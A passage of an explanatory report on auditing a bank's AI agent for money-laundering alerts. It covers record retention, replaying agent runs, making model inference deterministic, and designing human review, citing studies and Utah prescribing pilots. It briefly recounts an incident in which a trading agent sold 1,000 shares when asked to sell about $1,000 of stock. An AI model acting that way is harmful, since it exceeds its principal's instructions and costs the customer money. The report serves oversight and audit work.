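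How long to keep everything is less clear. Ren and colleagues find that neither the EU's logging rules nor the US rules for securities firms settle whether prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning count as records. A panel of lawyers and compliance executives in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) says existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI did the work. The bank could start with the five years that anti-money-laundering law requires for reports and their supporting documents.

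| Material | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs, tool results, decisions and approvals | Five years, including dismissals | A wrong dismissal may come to light years later, and rebuilding the run takes all of these |
| Format descriptions, prompts and gate rules | As long as any record refers to them | Nobody can interpret the record without them |
| Hashes and the auditor's copies | As long as the records they protect | They are the evidence that nobody altered a record |
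| Records behind an agent's saved notes | At least as long as the notes | A false note can affect later decisions |
| Debugging logs without customer data | 90 days | Engineers rarely need them after that |

The five-year period for dismissals is the hardest entry to defend, because almost all of those customers did nothing wrong. The bank could shorten the period for low-value payments, but it could not then investigate a launderer who had split a large sum into small ones. The privacy officer and the head of financial crime should agree on the period before launch and write down their reasons.

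## Replaying a run from its record

Suppose that in February 2027, eleven months after the furniture importer's payment, police tell the bank that the supplier was a front for money laundering. An inspector wants to know how the agent handled alert 0412, and the bank still has its record of the alert. An engineer might offer to "replay" the run, but people use that word for three different procedures.

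| | What runs again | Question it answers | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Playback** | The harness, using recorded model and tool responses | What happened? | The execution record and the old harness code |
| **Exact recomputation** | The model, on the recorded input | Did this model really produce this output? | The same model, and control over how the servers run it |
| **Live rerun** | The harness, the model and the tools | What would the system do now? | A working agent, and test copies of anything it can change |

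Answering the inspector's question requires playback. If the bank reran the alert live and got "escalate", it would learn very little about March 2026, because the vendor may have updated the model and the supplier may now be on the sanctions list. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes an open-source recorder for agents, calls rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later "a new experiment".

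Product labels can add to the confusion. NovaFabric has a replay mode called "exact" that does not run the model. It reports only whether a record meets two requirements for exact repetition, a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call. A bank that buys such a tool should ask what each mode runs.

### Playback from a log of events

Event sourcing keeps a list of every change and calculates the current state from the list, much as a bank can calculate a balance from an account's deposits and withdrawals. Most software instead stores the current state and overwrites it when something changes.

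In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) describes agent software that records every model request, model response, tool call and result in a log it can add to but never edit. To rebuild the state at any point, the software starts with an empty state and applies the logged events in order up to that point. *ESAA* (2026), a similar design for agents that write software, also stores a hash of the state, so an engineer can check the rebuilt state against it.

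Ordinary code can repeat its calculations during playback, but a model might give a different response. Nakajima's software therefore stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. It stores each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. During playback, the ordinary code runs again and rebuilds each request. If the hash matches a recorded one, the software returns the stored response or result without calling the model or the tool.

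In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three companies and produces a log of 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs from stored responses produced identical logs, each in under 30 seconds. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how often the records of a busy production system would replay cleanly.

A hash alone can't distinguish two identical requests. If the agent checks the same supplier twice and the sanctions list changes in between, playback has to return "no match" the first time and "match" the second. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Repair or Resample?* by checking each request's position in the run as well as its content.

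Nakajima's software offers two modes:

- **Permissive mode** returns stored responses where the requests match and makes fresh calls where they don't. This suits an engineer who has edited one prompt and wants to reuse the rest of the run.
- **Strict mode** compares every new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

The inspector needs strict mode, because permissive mode can mix what happened in March 2026 with what the model does today.

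### Four conditions for a valid playback

Luan and colleagues list four conditions under which playback faithfully reconstructs a run. They studied systems of several agents working together, but the conditions apply equally to a single agent.

| Condition | At the alert desk |
|---|---|
| The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before | The bank can still install the harness version from March 2026 |
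| Given the same inputs and responses, the code always does the same thing | The harness does not pick random numbers or read the clock |
| The record contains every outside influence on the run, including the order of events | It has every model output and tool result and, if lookups run in parallel, which one finished first |
| The software checks each request before returning a stored response | A search for the trading name never gets the result for the registered name |

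None of these conditions requires the model to produce the same output again. The bank could replay the run from its record even if the vendor had retired the model.

### Alert 0412, eleven months later

An engineer begins a strict playback on 10 February 2027.

1. The engineer installs the harness version named in the record on a computer with no connection to the bank's live systems.
2. The harness builds the first prompt. Its hash matches, so the playback software returns the stored model output, a request for a sanctions check on the supplier's registered name.
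3. The harness requests that check. The playback software returns "no match", the result from the list of 8 March 2026, even if the authorities have since added the supplier.
4. The second prompt also matches. Its stored output requests the customer profile, and the playback software returns the profile as it stood that day.
5. The harness builds the third prompt. The hash does not match, and playback stops.

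The engineer compares the two versions of the prompt. The original contains "customer for 6 years" and the new one "customer for 7 years". The profile gives only the date the importer opened its account, 2 February 2020. The harness reads the computer's clock to turn that date into a number of years, and nobody had listed the clock as an input.

In permissive mode, the harness would have sent the altered prompt to the current model. The model would quite likely have requested the risk score, as before, and the run might well have ended in "investigate" again. The engineer could then have reported a successful playback even though part of the run was new.

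Nakajima's rules forbid an agent's code from reading the clock or generating random numbers directly. The code must take the time from a recorded event instead. But nothing enforces this while a developer writes the code, so a mistake may go unnoticed until a strict playback fails. A playback on 10 March 2026 would have passed, because the importer was still a six-year customer then. The bank should therefore test each new version of its harness with the clock set a year ahead.

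To finish the old playback, the engineer sets the computer's clock back to the morning of 9 March 2026 and starts again. This time the third prompt matches, the risk score is 64, and the harness extracts "investigate" from the stored closing paragraph. When the harness tries to send the alert to the analysts' queue, the playback software returns the stored confirmation without changing the real queue.

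*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found many such dependencies. The researchers reran the recorded programs from 71 failed runs of an agent that writes short programs to operate simulated apps, without calling the model again. With the recorded settings, 42 runs reproduced the original outputs, database changes and test results. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did.

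Of the 29 mismatches under the recorded settings, 25 came from text about when a login would expire. When Liu and Lu let those programs finish, 24 made the same database changes as before, and the outcome of the other is unknown. Ignoring such text would still be risky, because a live model might react to it. In the other four runs, the outputs and test results matched but the databases did not, so a bank that compared only the agent's outputs would have accepted all four.

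### Old decisions under a new rule

The bank can also use its records to find out what would have happened under different rules. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate whose verdict depends only on the proposed action, the version of the policy and a snapshot of the system's state. The gate gives the same verdict whenever all three are unchanged. In Fatmi's example, a policy holds an email for human approval, and a stricter version refuses the same email.

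Suppose the agent may now dismiss alerts with risk scores up to 90, and the bank wants to lower that limit to 80. It can run a year of recorded dismissals through the new gate without calling the model. If 3% of the 1,600 daily dismissals had scores from 81 to 90, analysts would receive 48 more alerts a day, which is about two people's work.

The bank can't test every rule one alert at a time, because its gate also limits the total value the agent may dismiss for each customer. If the new rule blocks a customer's first dismissal, less of that limit has been used when the second alert arrives. The bank therefore has to process the old alerts in order and recalculate the totals as it goes.

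A test of a change to a tool's or gate's code has to run that code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns six recorded incidents into tests of this kind. In one, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test runs the corrected trading tool on the model's recorded request. If the tool's new limit works, it blocks the order. If the test also reused the tool's recorded response, it would return the old sale whether or not the new limit existed.

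Chawla and Koul then introduced 192 small faults into the corrected tools. Tests that ran the tools caught 51 of these faults, and tests that took everything from the record caught none. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because they did not change the result for the one input in each recording. The remaining 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the action. A recorded incident is therefore a good test of whether a fix stops that incident, but the bank needs other cases to check whether the rule is right near its threshold.

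### Changing one tool result

The inspector might ask whether the agent would have escalated the importer's alert if the sanctions check had returned a partial match. The engineer can play back the run as far as the check, replace "no match" with "partial match", and let the model continue live from there.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses this method on agents that search for information. It deletes one document from a list of search results, reruns the agent from that step, and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That conclusion is justified only if the agent would otherwise have continued the same way. If the model samples its words, a single rerun may differ by chance even with the document left in.

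*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to allow for chance. The method restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen action, replaces that action, and lets the agent continue five times. For the placebo, it keeps the original action and lets the agent continue another five times, then subtracts one success rate from the other. The bank could do the same with 20 continuations of each kind. If 14 ended in "escalate" after a partial match and 3 did so after no match, the partial match would have raised the escalation rate from 15% to 70%, an increase of 55 percentage points.

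Chance can strongly affect whether a run succeeds. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

### When the stored responses run out

After a partial match, the model might request a search for the supplier's trading name. The original run never made that search, so the record has no result for it. Khatchadourian notes that a fixed list of responses is not enough once an agent makes different requests, and that a controlled replay needs an explicit rule for requests that don't match. The bank could use a different rule for each purpose.

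| Rule for an unmatched request | When to use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report the request | Establishing what happened | The bank can't explore alternatives |
| Answer from a frozen copy of the data | Asking what the agent would have done that day | The bank has to keep dated copies of whole sources, such as the full sanctions list |
| Make a live lookup and mark the result as new | Asking what the agent would do today | The answer may differ from the one available at the time |
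| Carry out the action in a test copy of the system | Following a run that changes data | The copy may behave differently from the real system |

NovaFabric stops by default when a request has no stored response or when a stored response is left over, as would happen if the new run skipped a step. An operator can permit live calls, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes separate permissions for lookups, changes to data, effects outside the system, and tools whose effects are unknown. At the alert desk, a replay should never have permission to release a payment or file a report.

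Live lookups can fail during a replay for ordinary reasons. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the same one during the replay because it had received too many requests.

Actions that change data cause a different problem. Suppose a later version of the agent can create case files. Playback returns the stored confirmation that a file was created, but does not create the file again. If the run then continues live and the agent tries to read the file, the read will fail. To prevent this, the bank has to restore the case system to its state at that point or create the file in a test copy.

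Even with these precautions, a live continuation may not follow the original. Luan and colleagues compared two ways of reproducing 536 failures. Starting from scratch reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts, while playing back the steps before the failure and then continuing live reproduced it in 81%. In most cases, playback covered only two or three steps, but where it covered nine or more, its advantage over starting from scratch was about 26 percentage points.

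Hidden state can also affect what happens next. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, two reconstructions of a run had the same outputs, database contents and test results, but the program had received 20 different login tokens (codes that prove a user has logged in) in one and the same token every time in the other. When the researchers logged out with the latest token, the first token still worked only in the reconstruction with 20 different tokens.

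### What a successful playback does not prove

Playback reproduces a wrong decision as faithfully as a right one. Rhodes and Kang similarly note that a harmful run passes every check in their system if the rules permitted the harm.

Replaying a run also doesn't prove that the record is complete, although it does reveal some gaps. If the sanctions result is missing from the record, the playback software has nothing to return and stops. But if some forgotten code dismissed an alert without using the recorder, playback can't reveal the gap. Chawla and Koul warn that an unmarked call runs live during a replay, so that code could even dismiss an alert again, which is a good reason to disconnect the computer first. Rhodes and Kang also point out that nobody can find every undeclared input from the record alone. The engineer found the clock only because its reading had changed enough to alter the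 prompt.

A stored output might also not have come from the model. If someone replaced the output before the recorder sealed the record, and the later entries were consistent with the replacement, playback would still succeed because it never runs the model. Exact recomputation could expose the substitution.

Playing back a run does not show that the model would make the same decision again. If the bank played back an "investigate" run of the importer's alert a hundred times, it would get "investigate" every time, even though one of its five fresh runs ended in "dismiss". The bank must therefore not count playbacks as repeated runs when it measures decision agreement.

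### Is playback enough for accountability?

There is a good case that playback is enough for accountability, which depends on what the bank knew, what it did and whether it followed its procedures. When an analyst makes a mistake, an inspector reads the file and does not expect the analyst to reach the same decision again under identical conditions. Playback gives the inspector more than a file does, because it shows the old code processing the old inputs and which rules it applied. Rhodes and Kang argue that playback replaces interpreting logs with reconstructing the run, and they link this to the supervision and record-keeping rules for US securities firms.

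The case against replay is that a reconstructed run leaves out much of what people did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording each decision about a system, along with its owner, the reasons for it, any restrictions and the supporting documents. Replaying alert 0412 would not show who approved the agent for large first payments, or what evidence that person had. An inspector can also question an analyst about a decision, whereas a model asked about it later would generate a new explanation.

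For a single past decision, playback is probably enough if the bank also has those approvals on file. In the importer's case, playback shows that the agent searched for the registered name, found no match on the list then in force, and sent the alert to an analyst. Analyst 17 closed it. The inspector's next questions should therefore be about the analyst's reasons and the bank's procedures, and answering them doesn't require rerunning the model.

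If the inspector asks whether the bank would miss a similar payment tomorrow, the bank needs more than playback to answer. It has to run its current agent on similar alerts, several times each, and check how its analysts handle the alerts they receive.

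## Making the model compute the same output twice

If someone at the bank had replaced the model's output for alert 0412 before the recorder sealed it, playback would not reveal the switch. An engineer could check by rerunning the model on the recorded prompts and comparing the text, but only if the model reliably gives the same output for the same prompt. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that, because tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens.

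### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1,000, the second makes 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

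$$((1000+4)+4)+4 \;\to\; 1000 \qquad\qquad (1000+4)+(4+4) \;\to\; 1010$$

The exact answer is 1,012. The chips that run language models typically keep about seven digits when adding, so each rounding error is much smaller. But they often store intermediate results with only two or three digits, and a model performs billions of additions for every token.

### How other customers change the order

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. To keep a GPU busy, the server processes several requests together in a batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how batch size affects a sum. With one request, the GPU splits a row of four numbers between two processing units, which add a pair each. With four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows, which it adds from left to right. The row in the example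 above would come to 1,010 if its request were processed alone and 1,000 if it were processed in a batch of four.

A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will normally repeat its output, but the bank can't control how many other customers send requests at the same moment. Many people attribute the differences in output to parallel units finishing in a random order. Thinking Machines tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and got the same result every time.

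There are exceptions. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that some models with compressed weights did vary at random, because one piece of GPU code added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that output varied on an H100, an NVIDIA GPU, even with one request at a time. In one run, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put a different token first. The variation stopped when they switched off one of NVIDIA's software libraries.

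One changed token can alter everything after it. In September 2025, Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

A reworded biography would not matter to the alert desk, but a different tool call might. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that each required a function call, and two of the calls changed when only the batch changed. At that rate, about 64 of the bank's roughly 6,000 daily tool calls would depend on the server's other traffic.

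### Fixing the order, or checking the result

The most direct remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Software that does this is called batch-invariant. When Thinking Machines used it, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In the company's test of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU, the software took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each.

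SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, offer batch-invariant modes. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, SGLang's normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test, while its deterministic mode always gave one.

In these modes every request pays for repeatability, including those that don't need it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this on a server with 11 simultaneous requests. In normal mode it generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, SGLang had to slow them all down, and the total fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 by generating quickly and checking afterwards:

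1. The server generates a block of tokens, such as 64, in the normal way.
2. It recomputes the whole block in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first difference, replaces the one that differs, discards the rest and continues from there.

Checking 64 known tokens together takes much less time than generating them one by one, and more than half of the requests never needed a correction.

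CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built, keeps the fast GPU code and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt separately. When it generates output, it fills empty places in the batch with dummy tokens to keep the batch size fixed, for example at 256. Most GPU code computes every place in a fixed-size batch the same way, so a request gets the same result whichever place it occupies.

BlockLock also fixes the shape of the batch, but reads several prompts together. Its main version gives every batch the same number of rows and pads every prompt to a set width, so other customers' prompts can change without affecting the calculation.

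*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a serving system as deterministic if, with the model and setup fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling get bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible token. Qin and colleagues then built a system and used software to check a proof that it meets this definition. The proof covers how the system groups requests, splits long prompts and reuses earlier calculations. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU work as expected.

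The reported overheads are hard to rank because each team chose its own baseline, models and load. In the table, mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parts for each token, while dense models use all of them.

| Method | Reported cost or speed | Tested on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time than normal, on average | Qwen3-8B on an H200 | Dense models only at launch |
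| LLM-42 | 2% lower output when 1 request in 11 needs it | Llama-3.1-8B on H100s | Can't reuse calculations from an agent's earlier turns |
| CoRun | 15–324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Three large models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | Wasteful with few simultaneous requests |
| BlockLock | 5–7% more time than vLLM's normal mode, with four requests per batch | Five dense models on A6000, A100 and H100 GPUs | Holds only for a fixed batch size |
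| Vosti | 1.4–3.2 times the generation speed of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's | Seven Llama and Gemma models on an H200 | One GPU, and no mixture-of-experts models |

Some of the results conflict. When every request needed repeatable output, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and on one mixture-of-experts model LLM-42 discarded 45% of the tokens it generated. Qi and colleagues found that their own version of CoRun took about three times as long as BlockLock, but they gave it only four requests to fill 256 places. CoRun was designed for servers handling hundreds of requests at once.

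The evidence for repeatability also varies in strength. Zhao and colleagues support CoRun with a mathematical argument, but their test generated at most 8 tokens for each of 32 prompts per model. In the Feynman experiment, the outputs first differed at token 103, so an 8-token test could easily miss a fault.

### A switch in the settings is not proof

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against their stricter definition. Most setups passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B every setup failed some comparisons of every kind. One of vLLM's two setups matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server split the prompt differently. Different scores often lead to the same text, so these failures don't show how often a customer would see a different answer. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* labels the mode beta and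 lists the models on which developers have verified it. The list includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3.

The bank should therefore test the exact model and settings it plans to use, both when the server reuses earlier calculations and when an auditor checks a finished answer. An agent's harness sends the model a longer version of the same prompt after every tool call, and servers often save time by reusing their calculations for the part they have already processed. This reuse can change the order of addition. An auditor might want to check a finished answer by feeding it to the model all at once, which is faster than generating it again. But with one SGLang setup on Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from these two procedures matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons, although the setup passed every test in which only the batch changed. The auditor would therefore have to generate the text token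 by token, as the original run did.

### Repeating a random pick

Output can be repeatable at temperatures above zero because the same seed always gives the same "random" numbers. On a shared server, the difficulty is making sure each request gets its own numbers, whatever else is in the batch.

SGLang does this by adding a random amount $g_i$ to the logarithm of each token's probability $q_i$, then taking the token with the highest total:

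$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \left(\ln q_i + g_i\right)$$

If the $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the software picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. Suppose "escalate" has a probability of 60%, "investigate" 30% and "dismiss" 10%, and the random amounts are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. Adding these to the natural logs of the probabilities gives about −0.3, 0.3 and −2.6, so the software picks "investigate", which has the highest total. SGLang calculates the random amounts from the seed, so the same prompt and seed give the same pick. CoRun gets the same effect by attaching the random-number generator to the request instead of to its place in the batch.

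The bank should use a different seed for each run and record it. If it used one seed throughout its tests, every repeat of an alert would come out the same, and decision agreement would be 100% however much the model's decisions varied with the seed. For example, one of the importer's five fresh runs ended in "dismiss". If all five had used that run's seed, they would all have ended in "dismiss".

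### When the bank hosts the model

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can switch on one of these modes, usually with a single setting. It then needs to keep the same model file, serving software and type of GPU. Cankaya found that different cards of the same type gave identical results, as did versions 12.8 and 12.9 of NVIDIA's software on an A100, but the model's internal values changed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1. To recompute alert 0412 eleven months later, the bank would need its old software and either a suitable GPU or a program that imitates one.

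An even simpler option at this volume is for the bank to process one alert at a time on its own GPU, so the batch never varies. If a run takes about ten seconds, as the importer's did, 2,000 runs one after another take less than six hours. The bank would still have to turn off the reuse of earlier calculations and test for the kind of fault Qi and colleagues found on the H100. This approach would be far too slow for a company with millions of users, but it might be enough for a bank with one alert desk.

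Cankaya proposes letting the server run at full speed and recording what determines the order of addition, so that an auditor can recreate the same conditions. The record includes the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work is divided between GPUs, and the batch size at each step. In most setups, only the batch size changes during a run. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors. In a test of one part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values. The method fails where the GPU code adds numbers in the order they arrive.

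The auditor only needs to check a random sample, and the $3/p$ rule for test alerts applies here too. If 1% of the bank's records were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records the bank had. A matching output would be strong evidence that the recorded model produced the original, but a mismatch would be weaker evidence of tampering because a wrong software version could also cause it.

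### When the bank buys access

A bank that uses an API to send requests to a model on a vendor's servers cannot set the batch size or choose the GPU. OpenAI describes its models' output as "mostly deterministic" when a developer fixes the seed and all other settings. Its responses can include a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

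The seed option also isn't available in every OpenAI interface. In *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user points out that the newer interface lacks it. A reply in *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)* recommends going back to the older interface.

The bank can still record the fingerprint with every run. If the fingerprint changes, the bank has a reason to rerun its stored alerts, but a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that nothing has changed. The bank could also ask the vendor to keep the details on Cankaya's list and let an independent auditor recompute a sample. Without such an agreement, exact recomputation isn't possible, and the bank has to rely on playback, which needs none of this, and on repeated live runs.

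### Repeatable, correct and robust

Identical output is very useful for debugging. If the bank updates its harness and reruns 200 stored alerts on frozen data, every changed decision must come from the update. If outputs varied between runs, an engineer would have to run each alert many times to tell a new fault from chance. Identical output also helps in an audit where the inspector doesn't trust the firm's records, because the firm can't blame a mismatch on random variation.

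Computing the same output twice doesn't show that the output is right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system that gave every token a score of zero would meet their definition perfectly. The bank would also need as many test alerts as before, because the next real alert will almost never exactly match one in the test.

Robustness is what matters for the next alert. A decision is robust if it stays the same when the input changes in an irrelevant way. An agent that counted the letters in the prompt and escalated if the total was odd would be deterministic, but adding one letter to the supplier's name would reverse every decision. A language model is much more robust than that, but the methods above don't protect against the same kind of failure. They ensure that "customer for 6 years" produces the same output every time, but the output could still change if the prompt said "customer for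 7 years".

Determinism can hide a lack of robustness. Suppose the model gives "investigate" a probability of 51% and "dismiss" 49%. If it sampled from these probabilities, ten runs would probably produce both decisions, and the bank would know to send the alert to an analyst. At a temperature of zero with a fixed order of addition, all ten runs would produce "investigate", though a trivial change to the wording might have produced "dismiss".

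The bank can measure robustness separately. It could take 200 stored alerts and make 20 harmless variants of each, for example by changing the date format, writing "Ltd" as "Limited", or listing the tool results in a different order. That makes 4,000 runs, or two days' normal work for the agent. The bank would then calculate the share of variants that keep the original decision. It should also test changes that ought to matter, such as adding a partial sanctions match, because an agent that dismisses every alert would pass the first test.

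### What a rule on identical output would achieve

A rule that requires identical output for identical input, like the one in the draft Annex 22, has to define both "input" and "output". If the input includes every other request on the server, most systems already comply, but if it means only the customer's own prompt, most do not. The output could be the scores, the text or the decision, and two runs might give different scores but the same text, or different text but the same decision. The rule also has to specify whether the output must stay the same on a new GPU or after a software update, which most of these methods don't guarantee.

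The best argument for such a rule is that an inspector can check compliance with a clear pass or fail. The rule also forces a firm to know exactly which model and software it runs, which is useful even without the rule. The technical objection has become much weaker since September 2025, because a firm that hosts its own model can now meet the rule, often at moderate cost.

But the rule can lead a bank to choose the wrong system. Suppose a vendor's model misses 1 suspicious alert in 2,000 and varies slightly from run to run, while a model on the bank's own servers misses 1 in 200 and never varies. The rule would require the bank to use the model that misses ten times as many. A more sensible rule for an alert desk would limit wrong decisions, disagreement between runs and changes caused by harmless rewording, and would require exact recomputation only where an inspector has reason to doubt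 that the recorded output is genuine.

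## Organising human review

A limit on wrong decisions does little good after launch unless somebody checks what the agent decides. Analysts can check a decision before it takes effect, when they can still stop it, or afterwards, when they can only correct it. They can check every decision or only some. The choice depends largely on how long a useful check takes.

### Four ways to organise review

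If analysts spend three minutes on each of the bank's 2,000 daily alerts, review takes 100 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. Three minutes is enough to read the tool results and the agent's closing paragraph, but not to investigate the payment. If analysts instead spent 20 minutes deciding each alert from scratch, the bank would have no use for the agent.

Suppose the agent dismisses 1,600 alerts a day and sends the other 400 to people. The bank has four basic designs to choose from.

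| Design | Work for the bank | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision beforehand | 2,000 alerts at 3 minutes: 100 hours a day | Can stop a wrong decision | Reviewers almost never meet an error, so their attention drifts |
| Decide a random 5% of dismissals again | 80 alerts at 20 minutes: 27 hours a day | Estimates how often the agent is wrong | Leaves 95% of dismissals unchecked |
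| Review flagged dismissals | 100 alerts, say, at 20 minutes: 33 hours a day | Puts the effort into doubtful alerts | Misses mistakes that raise no flag |
| Audit afterwards | 300 alerts at 20 minutes: 100 hours a quarter | Can reveal patterns across months | The money has usually gone |

A random sample reveals a serious decline fairly quickly. If the agent began to miss 5% of suspicious alerts, it would make two wrong dismissals a day, and the sample would include one about every ten days. But if the agent missed exactly 1 in 1,000, the bank's limit, the sample would include a wrong dismissal only about once every 500 days, so sampling can't replace the test before launch.

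An audit can compare results across groups of cases to find some of the repeatable mistakes that a system makes with high confidence and does not flag, as the drug company with the misleading incident ratings eventually did.

The bank will probably want a mixture. It could require approval beforehand for dismissals above a certain value, review flagged dismissals the same day, and use the random sample and the quarterly audit to find what the other checks miss.

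### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a design that loosens over time. Under a one-year pilot that runs until 5 October 2027, AI from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the patients are adults without severe acne, and the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

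For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which extends to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's blog, gives a different version of the review process. In this version, two physicians independently approve each early prescription, reviews in the middle stage happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of prescriptions a month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The safety protocol attached to the company's agreement with the state is the binding version.

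By the rule used earlier for test alerts, a run of reviews without an error rules out only fairly high error rates.

| Reviewed cases, all without error | Highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

According to ABC News, the company may move the pilot to its next stage if the AI and physicians agree 95% of the time, no serious adverse events occur, and the state approves in writing. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. A serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would not appear among 500 patients about 61% of the time.

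The final stage is even worse at catching individual errors. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 were wrong, a 10% sample would include at least one wrong prescription in about 41% of months. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where most errors do little harm and patients can message a physician, but it would not be acceptable for a blood thinner.

A bank that copied Utah's numbers would learn much less, because only one alert in 50 is suspicious. The first 500 alerts would arrive within a quarter of a day and contain about ten suspicious ones. Even if the agent handled all ten correctly, it could still be missing 26% of suspicious alerts overall. The bank should define each stage by the number of suspicious alerts. Reaching 500 suspicious alerts would take 25,000 alerts in total, or twelve and a half days of traffic.

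### Agreement is not accuracy

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. The value of that figure depends on how reliable the clinicians' own judgements are, and an older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI handles prescription renewals, gives some idea of this. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs and has a longer initial review period than Nolla's, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

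ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions to renew prescriptions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The second physicians apparently disagreed with about two thirds of the first physicians' objections. But if they reviewed only cases where the first physician disagreed with the AI, agreement could not have fallen, because they would have missed any case in which both were wrong.

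The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent review.

Raw agreement also treats every disagreement as equally serious. Doctronic grades disagreements by medical risk, and none in the cases reported during roughly the first three months was graded above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The bank could also grade disagreements by severity, so that a reviewer preferring "escalate" to "investigate" counts less than one finding a wrong dismissal.

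### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not mention.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often physicians follow wrong advice from a language model. In the experiment, 46 physicians answered medical questions both unaided and with a model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But a reviewer's job is to notice when the model is wrong, and the physicians were much worse at that.

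| Situation | Overall | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the right answer | 64.3% | 34% | 77% |
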